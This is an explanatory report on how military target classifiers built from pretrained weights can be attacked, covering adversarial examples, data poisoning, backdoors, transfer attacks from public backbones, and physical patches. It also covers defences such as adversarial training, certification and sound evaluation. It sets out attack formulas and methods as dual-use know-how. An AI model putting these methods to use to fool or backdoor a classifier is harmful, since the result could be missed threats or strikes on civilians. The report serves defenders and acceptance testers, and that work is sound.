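# Adversarial examples, data poisoning and pretrained weights in object classifiers used for targeting

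## How a target classifier is built from pretrained weights, and where it can be attacked

A target classifier is a program that takes an image and names the military objects in it, such as tanks, trucks, aircraft and people. Armed forces use classifiers to search drone video, propose targets to analysts, and keep a drone aimed at a vehicle in the last seconds before impact. Most are now neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from examples rather than from a programmer. Developers usually download a network that somebody else has already trained on everyday photographs, then train it further on a smaller set of military images. This saves time and money, but the finished system then includes work by people its owner has never met.

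### From pixels to a labelled box

An image reaches the network as a table of numbers, 307,200 of them for a 320-by-320-pixel image with one value each for red, green and blue. The first layer slides small filters over this table. A 3-by-3-pixel filter has 27 multipliers, one for each colour value beneath it. At every position, the program multiplies each colour value by its multiplier, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function that shrinks negative values toward zero. The result is a new table with high values wherever the image resembles the filter, for instance along an edge between dark and light. Later layers filter the tables from earlier layers in the same way, so they respond to larger and more specific features, roughly progressing from corners to wheels to outlines.

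The multipliers are the network's weights, and a modern detector has millions of them. The part that turns pixels into general features is the backbone. A smaller part behind it, the head, turns the features into an answer. In a plain image classifier the answer is one label for the whole picture. The head computes a raw score z for each class, and a standard formula converts the scores into shares:

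p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for car, truck and tank become 67, 24 and 9 percent. The percentages always add up to 100, even when the picture shows something else, such as a cow.

An object detector evaluates many places in the image at once. For each place, it produces four numbers that define a box, plus a score for each class. The program then drops the boxes that score below a threshold and removes duplicates. The remaining boxes appear with their labels on the operator's screen.

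Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO. They gathered 1,456 images from public online sources and labelled 2,438 objects in them as civilian car, military truck or military tank. They then took published weights for two versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, and adapted them to these three classes.

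The adapting works like all training of neural networks. The program runs a training image through the network and measures the gap between the output and the label that a person gave it. This gap is the loss, L. The program then shifts every weight w slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller:

new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is a small step size. Pretraining repeats this update over a large general collection of images, and fine-tuning then starts from the downloaded weights and repeats it over a small specialised collection. Liezenga and colleagues went through their training set 30 times. Their two detectors reached F1 scores of 94.2 and 94.9 percent on untampered data. F1 combines precision (the share of reported objects that are right) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector reports) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

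The weights file contains millions of decimal numbers. Nobody writes a rule for "tank", so an inspector can't find one in the file and check it.

### Why armed forces start from public weights

COCO, a public collection that developers commonly use to train detectors, holds 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects. It has over two hundred times as many images as the TNO set and about a thousand times as many labelled objects. COCO includes cars and trucks but no tanks. Still, much of what a network learns in order to recognise a truck (edges, wheels, the look of metal in sunlight) also helps it recognise a tank, so a developer who starts from COCO weights needs far fewer tank images. Liezenga and colleagues describe military development without pretrained models or open datasets as extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

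*Training YOLO Models for Real-Time Object Detection on UAV*, a Ukrainian university project, illustrates what fine-tuning adds. The project merged open datasets of tanks, armoured vehicles, civilians and civilian cars, and first ran a very small YOLO model on them with its COCO weights unchanged. The model scored 0.305 on mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that here counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. After 100 passes of training, it scored 0.736. Some of that gain presumably comes just from adding classes that COCO lacks.

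Cost also favors building on pretrained models. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study with evidence up to December 2024, Ukrainian engineers build on open-source tools and existing vision models to save development time. They train small models on small datasets, drawn partly from social media, because the models must run on cheap chips in single-use drones.

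The scarcity of military images is easing, at least for Ukraine and its partners. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes a training platform with 5 million annotated battlefield frames. *Over half a million hours of drone footage* (Hubina, June 2026) reported that the US labelling firm Enabled Intelligence was offering Ukrainian combat video for training. A country with that much material could in principle pretrain its own backbone. It would then depend less on weights trained by others and more on whoever collected, cut and labelled the video.

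### The build chain and who can interfere

Eight steps lie between a photograph and a drone that acts on one.

The first step is to collect images and label what is in them. Anyone who posts pictures online can slip altered ones into a set that developers scrape from the web, and the staff of a labelling firm can alter labels. An enemy can also tamper with the data without access to a computer. Liezenga and colleagues point out that it might fix patterns to buildings or vehicles that it expects the other side to film. The defender still writes the labels in that case, which makes the attack harder. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes a government data room that opens millions of annotated frames to domestic firms and foreign partners. Permission to read such an archive does not include permission to change it, but every working copy is another place where someone could alter the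 data.

In the next stage, pretraining, the publisher of the weights controls the images, the labels, the training code and the final weight values. A buyer who receives only the weights cannot directly inspect the images, labels or code.

The publisher then posts the file on a model hub, a website for sharing trained networks. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. Anyone with access to the publisher's account, including a thief with the password, can replace the file, and so can an insider at the hub. A stranger can also post a doctored copy under a similar name. To guard against these attacks, the buyer needs provenance, a record of who made the model, what data and code they used, and who has handled it since.

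When the buyer downloads the weights, an intruder on its network or in its internal file store can replace the file. Files in some model formats can also run code when opened, so a download may carry ordinary malware along with the weights.

The weights file then goes to a contractor or an in-house team for fine-tuning. The team chooses the images, writes or checks the labels, and runs a training script that depends on dozens of software libraries written by other people. The images, labels, script and libraries can each change the result. Sometimes the computer also belongs to someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a freelance team in Russia that rented a remote machine to train models for a drone swarm. The team trained its classifier on Ukrainian combat footage scraped from the internet, with "enemy" and "friendly" as classes, so it relied on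 images from the side it meant to attack.

A dishonest or careless tester can leave a fault in the classifier, though testing doesn't introduce one. If the same supplier provides the training and test images, both sets can have the same gaps. And if a behaviour appears only when an image contains a particular pattern, testing won't trigger it unless a test image contains that pattern.

Engineers shrink the network before loading it onto the device, because small onboard chips cannot run the full-size version fast enough. Quantization rounds each weight to a coarser number, for example from 32 bits to 8, and pruning removes weights that contribute little. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, cites research on object detectors in which the rounding itself triggers hidden behaviour.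 Such a network could pass every test at full precision and misbehave only in the version on the drone. Whoever accepts the system should therefore test the converted file on the device that will run it.

Finally, once the classifier is in use, the enemy controls much of what the camera records. It can cover and move its vehicles or paint them, as Russian crews have done with striped trucks. Developers respond by adding new training images, and CSIS reports that target-recognition models in Ukraine need a constant supply of them. Each update repeats most of the chain, so an acceptance test of the first version is weak evidence about later versions.

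Smith and Ingram argue that, for an attacker who already has access to the computers, ordinary intrusion is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that dominate the academic literature. That seems right for a defended military network, but an attacker can contribute to a public hub or an open image collection without any intrusion.

### Changing the picture or changing the model

If the surrounding software works correctly, a detector's output depends only on the image and the weights. The main attacks differ in whether the attacker must tamper with the model or its data before delivery.

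In an attack using an adversarial example, the model is exactly what its makers intended, but the attacker alters the input so that the model misclassifies it. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known case from 2013 in which researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a school bus. The network classified the altered photograph as an ostrich, though a person still sees a bus. Faint noise is of little use against a camera that the attacker cannot reach, so an attacker in the field is more likely to use an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern placed in the scene.

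An attacker's options depend on how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model and can calculate which change to the image will raise the loss fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model and must either learn from its outputs or compute the example on a different model and hope it also works on the target. An example that works on both is said to transfer. Public weights make transfer easier, because the enemy can download the same backbone from the same hub. The attacker may get the rest of the system through capture or theft. The Insider reported in August 2026 that specialists had opened the computer from a downed Russian drone and found unencrypted data, including code that listed the categories of objects the drone was to attack. Anthropic describes a group with apparent ties to Russian intelligence that stole the complete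 development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days taking it apart. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software to guard against this.

Data poisoning requires the attacker to alter training images or labels before the model learns from them. Crude poisoning makes the model worse, but Liezenga and colleagues note that ordinary testing will expose a detector that fails on every tank. A patient attacker wants a fault that such testing will miss.

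A backdoor is such a fault. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, and then does what the attacker chose. The trigger may be a pattern, an object or some property of the image. In an early demonstration that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a yellow square on a stop sign made a network classify it as a speed limit sign. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, explains in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, since a common one would activate the backdoor during testing and raise suspicion. It gives the example of a model that separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing, with a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

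Poisoning is the best-studied of several ways to plant a backdoor. Smith and Ingram cite work in which false labels on unaltered images were enough. They also cite attackers who edit a finished model's weights directly, without using training data. Backdoors can also enter through compromised training software or the rounding step described above. Most simply, a malicious publisher can train a backdoor into a model before posting it. A buyer who scans the fine-tuning images for poison therefore covers only one of these routes, and hasn't checked the images used to train the downloaded weights. The TNO team tested poisoning only at the fine-tuning stage, where the attack needed a large share of poisoned images to have much effect.

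Attackers and testers both measure success by the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the result the attacker wanted. This rate means little without the rate of the same error on clean inputs. If a detector labels 20 percent of untouched cars as trucks, a 20 percent success rate with the trigger present is no evidence that the trigger works.

The vocabulary in this field is loose. IARPA treats "Trojan", "backdoor" and "data poisoning" as names for one thing, and Liezenga and colleagues call their trigger an "adversarial patch". A printed square on a tank's turret could be either a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch. A trigger works because someone tampered with that particular model, so clean weights from another source would fix the problem. An adversarial patch exploits a weakness in an untampered model, and a clean, fully documented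 replacement may have the same weakness.

### How such classifiers are used in current wars

Some of these systems are tools for analysts. The US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. In Maven and similar systems, an image classifier is one source of evidence among many, including intercepted signals and open sources. Performance figures for such systems are rare, but Ukraine's defence ministry says its Avengers software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in the video streams of the military's DELTA network, and takes 2.2 seconds per item.

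Other classifiers run on drones. The ministry counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use for strikes and more than 200 Ukrainian companies that make AI-enabled drones. One drone in service is the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene aircraft that reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL in June 2026, the software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone then follows and strikes it by itself, so one person can oversee several drones. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports a Janes weapons expert's view that the Hornet's developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

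Sources disagree about how much the operator decides. Some experts told RFE/RL that the Hornet could find and strike targets without human involvement, but a spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology programme, said that a human always authorises the strike. A defence ministry official likewise told UNITED24 Media that the AI detects and recommends, while the operator decides. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Russia's V2U drone as probably fully autonomous, because Ukrainian technicians found none of the parts an operator would need to control it.

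Many of these weapons probably run on open pretrained weights, given how the rest of the industry works, but the public evidence is thin. CSIS describes Ukrainian developers' use of existing vision models only in general terms. The Russian systems that it links to named open models, such as Llama and Qwen, use language models, not object detectors. The university project with YOLO is documented in detail, but there is no sign that anyone fielded the result. No public account firmly links a named weapon in service to a named set of downloaded detector weights, so someone who has to accept such a system will have to ask the supplier.

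### What a missed target and a false target cost

A detector can name the wrong class, draw the box in the wrong place, report objects that are not there, or report nothing. For the user, these failures result in either a missed target or a false target. A missed target is a real tank that the system ignores or labels as a car, so the unit in its path gets no warning. A false target is a car, a bus or a heap of scrap that the system labels as a tank. At best, this wastes a munition. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. At worst, a false target kills people who have no part in the war, or starts a new war. Homeland Security News Wire reports that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts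 to think it carried nuclear components for Iran.

In the TNO example, the most worrying confusion is between cars and trucks, because Hornets target trucks on roads that civilians also use. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a system trained on military buses must not extend the class to school buses. The F1 score weights false alarms and misses equally, so two detectors that both score 94 percent can carry very different risks. Lowering a detector's threshold helps it find more tanks but also makes it flag more cars. Whoever accepts the system should know who chose the threshold and why.

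A human operator is more likely to catch an attack that creates a false target than one that hides a real vehicle. An operator who sees a box around a family car can reject it, but when a vehicle is hidden, no box appears for the operator to reject or correct. The operator can also reject false targets only while the link to the drone holds. Ukraine's defence ministry presents it as an advantage that a drone can continue to its target after jamming has cut off the operator, but if the tracker switches from a truck to the car beside it in those last seconds, the operator cannot stop the drone.

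## Measuring how easily crafted images fool the classifier

To measure how well a model withstands adversarial examples, a tester alters each test image within a fixed limit and records the share that the model still classifies correctly, called its robust accuracy. This figure means little unless the tester also reports the accuracy on unaltered images, the size of the limit and the method of attack, which matters because a weak attack can make almost any model look safe.

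### How small changes add up

Take the simplest possible model, which gives an image a score for "tank" by multiplying every pixel value by a weight and adding up the products. The image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. An attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 8/255, about 3 percent of the range from black to white. The attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one, so each change raises the score:

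change in score = ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = 8/255 × 10,000 × 0.01 ≈ 3.1

The average pixel adds only 0.0003 to the tank's score, but together the pixels add 3.1. If the raw scores for car, truck and tank were 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, this would raise the tank's share from 9 to roughly 70 percent. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, it typically shifts the score by 0.03, a hundredth as much. So a model that copes well with grainy video may still be easy to fool with a crafted image.

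Neural networks aren't linear, but over small distances they behave roughly as if they were. The attacker also gets the necessary arithmetic for free. Training already computes how the loss L changes with each weight, and the same procedure computes how L changes with each pixel. The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

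x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the original image, and L is the loss for the correct label. The gradient is only a good guide close to the image where the program computed it, so a stronger attack takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives this repeated form:

x_(t+1) = clip[x_t + α × sign(∂L/∂x_t)]

The clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Researchers call this attack projected gradient descent when it starts from a random point.

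RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under attack, lists a normally trained network that scores 94.78 percent on the clean images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplane, car and truck. When the attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range, the network scores 0.00 percent.

### How much the attacker has to know

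That zero applies to an attacker who has the model's weights. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less about the model. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 73 percent accuracy and attacked it with the one-step method. For attackers who lacked the weights, they trained a stand-in model, computed the altered images on it, and showed those images to the target. "Architecture" here means the number and arrangement of the layers.

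| What the attacker has | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and architecture | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

With ten classes, random guessing scores about 10 percent, so even the black-box attacker leaves the model close to useless. Blurring the stand-in model's training images, to imitate an enemy with a different camera, helped the defender by only 2 points. Zhang and colleagues sensibly advise the US military to protect its training data and design details, but complete secrecy saved only 10 points out of 65 in this test.

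The researchers also tried keeping spare models in reserve, to swap in if the enemy stole the one in use. The swap turns a white-box attack back into a black-box one, but each spare needs its own training data. When they split the data three ways, each model kept only 10 to 12 percent accuracy under the black-box attack, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data.

The small experiment used a simple network, tiny photographs and a one-step method, which is the weakest of the standard attacks. A repeated attack would probably have pushed the white-box figure close to zero, so the true value of secrecy may be larger than 10 points. Zhang and colleagues caution that results will vary from case to case and recommend similar tests on the models the military uses.

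The attacks were also digital, so an enemy would already need to be inside the defender's network, where it would have more destructive options. The researchers conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to military systems than the academic literature implies, partly for this reason and partly because printed patches did poorly in their own drone trial.

### Attacks computed on public weights

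Adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar pictures rely on similar features. RAND's black-box attacker had to train a stand-in for the target model from scratch, but if the target is a fine-tuned public model, the original public weights are a much better stand-in. Fine-tuning usually changes much of the backbone only slightly, and some developers freeze most of it and train only the last layers.

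An attacker doesn't need to know what the classifier is for. Disturbing the backbone's features is enough, because the head bases its answer on them whatever it classifies. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports that attacks on three vision transformers, a common modern type of backbone, worked nearly as well without labels as with them. The attack without labels caused errors on 97 to 98 percent of images at a perturbation limit of only 2/255, while a standard iterative attack that used labels caused errors on 100 percent or just under.

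*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) describes attacks on fine-tuned models using adversarial examples computed on the pretrained models they were built from, and warned that someone could publish a pretrained network to enable such attacks. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that models built on weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, were more sensitive to adversarial changes than models trained only on the target task.

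The best-known early measurement comes from *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022). Ban and Dong found that fine-tuning least changed the early layers, which respond to edges and textures. They then used the public weights to compute a single pattern of faint noise that disturbs those layers, and added it to every test image of ten fine-tuned tasks. The attack's average success rate was 72, 78 and 95 percent for three backbones.

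Those averages somewhat overstate how well the attack works. "Success" here is the error rate on altered images, so it includes images that the model would have got wrong anyway. Ban and Dong also saved the pattern at four stages of the computation and reported the best result, but a real attacker couldn't tell which stage was best without access to the target. Success also varied by task, ranging from 11 percent to 95 percent for one backbone.

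Later attacks are more reliable. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed separate noise for each image and reached an average error rate of 93 percent on models in which every layer had been fine-tuned. Full fine-tuning gave almost no protection, since the rate was 95 percent when the developer had frozen the public weights and trained only small add-on modules.

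Zheng and colleagues also attacked an object detector through its public backbone. Its mean average precision on COCO, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 51.5 to 35.6. A single noise pattern made by Ban and Dong's method lowered it almost as much, to 35.7. The detector kept about two thirds of its score, much more than the classifiers did. This isn't good evidence that detectors are harder to fool, because the noise covered only one corner region of each image.

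The most relevant test for a military reader is by Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*. They took four networks with public ImageNet weights and retrained the last layers to sort aerial photographs into classes such as airport, harbour and storage tanks. The attack used only the public weights and 5,000 everyday photographs, none of them aerial. Accuracy fell from around 90 percent to between 5 and 28 percent. The conditions favoured the attacker, since most layers were frozen and each pixel value could change by up to 16/255 of its range, which is a generous limit.

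Bai and colleagues also show that attacks work better when the attacker knows the target's backbone. One of their targets, a widely used network called ResNet-50, scored 94 percent on clean aerial images. Its accuracy fell to 14 percent when the attacker computed the noise on the public ResNet-50 weights. It fell to 39 percent when the attacker used a smaller network from the same family, and to 61 and 64 percent with two networks from a different family. A supplier who advertises which public backbone its product uses therefore makes the product easier to attack.

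If the evaluator in this case had chosen the wrong source model, the ResNet-50 would have looked four times as robust as it was. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of programs that recognise faked images, notes that a low success rate may only show that the source and target models were a poor match. It found that a shared backbone and shared pretraining both help an attack to transfer.

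Most of these attacks aim for any wrong label, but an enemy may want a particular one, such as having its tanks labeled as civilian cars. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a reference image of the desired class and alters other images until the public backbone produces nearly the same features for them. The head, whatever its classes, then tends to give them the same label as the reference image. Average success ranged from 61 to 100 percent, depending on which image collections the attacker and the defender used. The backbones were small networks pretrained on CIFAR-10, so it remains unclear how well the attack works on the large backbones used in modern detectors.

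Classifying video, such as drone footage, does not by itself protect a classifier from crafted inputs. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) reports that attacks computed using only openly published video models also mislead the specialised models built on them.

### What adversarial training buys and costs

The main defence is to train on attacked images. For each batch of training images, the program first computes an attack against the model's current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that solve

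minimise over w: average of [ maximum of L(w, x + δ, y) over all changes δ no larger than ε ]

where y is the correct label. A ten-step attack needs ten extra gradient computations before every update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much work.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary models, reports the best published results. RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, meaning their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scores 93.6 percent on clean images and 75.28 percent under attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the best model scores 78.80 percent on clean images and 62.12 percent under attack with a smaller limit of 4/255. The top CIFAR-10 model in late 2020 scored 65.87 percent under attack. Progress since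 then has been slow, and the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

Robust models are less accurate on clean images. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model is wrong on 0.5 percent of them and the most robust one on 6.4 percent, though part of that gap is due to differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the image collection and the type of limit. For ImageNet the difference was 8.5 points.

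Whether a robust model is the better choice depends on how often the enemy attacks. The average robust ImageNet model keeps 46.7 percent accuracy under attack. If an undefended model gets every altered image wrong, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall, despite losing 8.5 points on clean images, only when the enemy alters more than about 15 percent of the images. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but an enemy will choose to alter the images that matter most. A buyer might reasonably accept more errors on empty fields in exchange for fewer on hidden launchers.

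Developers can also start from weights that someone else has already trained adversarially. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned such a backbone, their attack's success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 30 percent, or to below 45 percent when they trained only add-on modules. This is probably the least demanding measure in this section for a team with few images and little computing power. However, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 models and found that examples computed on adversarially trained ones transfer better to other models, so a robust backbone on a public hub is also a better tool for attackers.

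RobustBench covers whole-image classifiers, and its figures don't apply to detectors, which can also misplace a box or fail to draw one. Zheng and colleagues measured a drop from 51.5 to 35.6 on an undefended detector, so their result doesn't show what a defended one could achieve. Anyone buying a detector should expect the supplier to measure robustness on the product itself.

### Guarantees instead of tests

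Adversarial training does not prove that a classifier is robust, because it shows only that certain attacks failed, and a better attack may succeed. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer for a given image.

One way to get such a guarantee is to track the range of values that each layer could produce if every pixel varied within its limit. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, no change within those limits can alter the answer. In deep networks, these ranges widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to guarantee much, unless the developer trains the network to keep them narrow.

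A second method, randomized smoothing, works with any network. The program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is above one half, no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guarantee reaches R = 0.58.

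The guaranteed distance of 0.58 covers only small changes. Spread evenly over the 10,000-pixel image in the example, it allows a change of about 1.5/255 per pixel. A change of 8/255 at every pixel has a length of 3.1, more than five times the guaranteed distance. Stronger noise extends the guarantee but also hides details that the model needs, so ordinary accuracy falls, presumably first for small, distant vehicles.

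The method is also slow. To establish with 99.9 percent confidence that p is at least 0.99, the program must classify at least 688 noisy copies of a single image and give them all the same label. This may be acceptable for an analyst who wants a second opinion on one photograph, but it is probably too slow for the cheap chip of a single-use drone, which has to process many frames a second.

A certificate also covers only the kind of change it was computed for. A guarantee against faint noise across the whole picture does not cover a bright printed patch, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

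### How a poorly chosen attack flatters a model

Published claims of robustness have often been too high. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that when the developers of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models, most were over 10 percentage points less robust than first claimed. In the late-2020 RobustBench ranking, four published defences with 89 to 94 percent accuracy on unaltered images had only 0 to 1.4 percent accuracy under attack.

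Gradient masking often makes a classifier seem harder to fool than it is. Some defences make the gradient tiny, jagged or random, so an attack that follows it changes the image in ways that don't fool the classifier. Images that do fool it still exist, and an attacker can find them by computing the attack on another model or by observing how the output scores respond to trial changes. AutoAttack includes a method of the second kind, which needs no gradients.

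The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. If the system blurs its input first, for example, the tester computes the gradient through the blur. A supplier with an unusual defence can't rely on AutoAttack alone. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the ranking, considers adaptive evaluations valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise, so the ranking restricts which kinds of defence may enter. The paper also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a result as suspiciously good.

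Zheng and colleagues' results show how testing against the wrong attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to withstand noise patterns made by Ban and Dong's method. It kept 98 percent accuracy against those patterns but only 26 percent against noise computed for each image. A second classifier, trained on the per-image noise, kept 88 percent or more against both, but its accuracy on clean images was 90.5 percent instead of 97.7. The 88 percent figure comes from attacks computed on the public weights, so it doesn't show what would happen if the enemy captured the defended model and attacked it directly.

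RAND's second proposed defence has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of each image in a way an enemy would find hard to copy. This made the attacks much less effective, but the model's ordinary accuracy fell by 20 percent. The researchers did not test an attacker who had learned the scrambling method, perhaps by opening a downed drone, and could account for it when computing the attack.

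A reviewer without the time to design new attacks can still check a supplier's report for signs of flawed testing. A repeated attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack, and a white-box attack at least as much as a black-box one. If either does less, the gradients were probably misleading. Robust accuracy should also fall toward zero as the limit on pixel changes grows, because an attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace the whole picture. If accuracy is still high at that point, the attack was faulty.

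### Why genuine weights don't solve the problem

Zheng and colleagues downloaded their weights from GitHub and Hugging Face, as a developer would. The files were vulnerable as published, so a valid signature, a matching checksum and a complete training history would not have changed the error rates.

Provenance helps with testing because an evaluator who knows the backbone and the exact version of its weights can compute attacks on that same public file, as an enemy would, and run them against the fine-tuned model in the form that will go on the device. The supplier should give the evaluator these details without advertising them. The test should report errors by class, since an average can hide the fact that attacks make the model mistake tanks for cars more easily than the reverse.

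A good robustness result wouldn't rule out tampering, because some backdoors act like adversarial examples that only their maker knows how to produce. An acceptance file therefore needs separate evidence on where the weights came from and how the model behaves under attack.

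## Testing patches, paint and decoys under field conditions

An enemy who can't access the video file has to change the scene in front of the camera by printing a patch, repainting a truck or building a decoy. Distance, angle, light, printing and movement all degrade the pattern before it reaches the detector, so an attack that works perfectly on an image file may have no effect in the field.

### How much of a patch reaches the detector

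Distance usually does the most damage. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give the standard formula for the number of pixels an object covers:

pixels = f × L / d

Here L is the object's width, d is its distance from the camera, and f is the focal length in pixels. The focal length equals half the image width divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, f is 960 / tan 30°, or about 1,663. With a zoom lens that narrows the view to 10 degrees, f is about 10,970.

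| Distance | Width of a one-metre patch, 60-degree view | Same patch, 10-degree view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 166 pixels | 1,097 pixels |
| 30 m | 55 pixels | 366 pixels |
| 120 m | 14 pixels | 91 pixels |
| 3 km | 0.6 pixels | 4 pixels |

An altitude limit for patches therefore means little unless the tester also states the lens and patch size. Many detectors also shrink each frame before processing it, so the tester should count pixels at the detector's input. For example, if a detector reduces a 1,920-pixel frame to 640 pixels, the patch at 30 metres covers 18 pixels instead of 55.

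Patches lose their fine detail first in the field. Shrestha and colleagues designed a two-metre roof decal as a grid of 256 by 256 coloured cells, for a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 centimetres of ground. Each pixel averages about seven cells in each direction, so the decal becomes a blurred picture 36 pixels wide. Viewing it at an angle removes more detail, because a flat roof patch looks half as long from 60 degrees off the vertical as it does from straight above, and a third as long from 70 degrees.

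Movement smears the pattern. A truck crossing the view at 20 metres a second travels 4 centimetres during a 1/500-second exposure, which produces a 2-pixel smear at 30 metres with the wider lens. At dusk, a 1/50-second exposure produces a 22-pixel smear that removes much of the detail.

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the printed versions were on average 46 percent less vivid. This loss of colour was a weak defence against adversarial patches. When the researchers allowed only colours that their printer could produce, the patch became more effective against three of six models that label every pixel and less effective against two of four object detectors.

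Attackers prepare for these losses by computing a patch over many simulated views, with varied distances, angles and lighting, but this makes the patch weaker. Patches that Shrestha and colleagues computed for a single image each erased, on average, 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. A patch that had to work on every vehicle and view erased 6.5 percent. Success on a single image is therefore poor evidence of how well a printed patch would work in the field.

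### RAND's Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested printed patches outdoors by driving a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with open high desert, dense foliage and a few buildings, while a professional drone photographer filmed it from altitudes of 0 to 400 feet (122 metres). They attached patches to the Jeep, laid others on the ground along its route, and also filmed it without any patches.

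The researchers ran the video through three detectors of the same design, each trained on a different set of images. Two of the sets, xView and Cars Overhead with Context, were public collections of urban scenes from above. The third was RAND's own drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. The researchers made white-box attacks on all three detectors, and when they inserted the patches digitally into images from these collections, detection fell to nearly zero for every detector.

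The printed patches had much less effect. At 100 feet they interfered with how the detectors located the Jeep, and in the published examples the detectors drew boxes round two objects instead of one. Above roughly 100 feet the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. If RAND's camera resembled the wide one in the table, this happened at around 55 pixels per metre of patch.

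The conditions were difficult for the detectors as well as the patches. None of the three detectors had a class for Jeeps, two had not been designed for desert scenes, and the xView model often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. All three still located it in most of the clean frames, so the comparison has some value. But the RAND report gives no detection rates by altitude, so readers can't tell how sharply the effect fell off. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), a technical paper by members of the same team and apparently about the same trial, calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". That is too strong, because one patch caused a detector to draw two boxes on a single Jeep, although an operator who saw both boxes would still look at the right spot.

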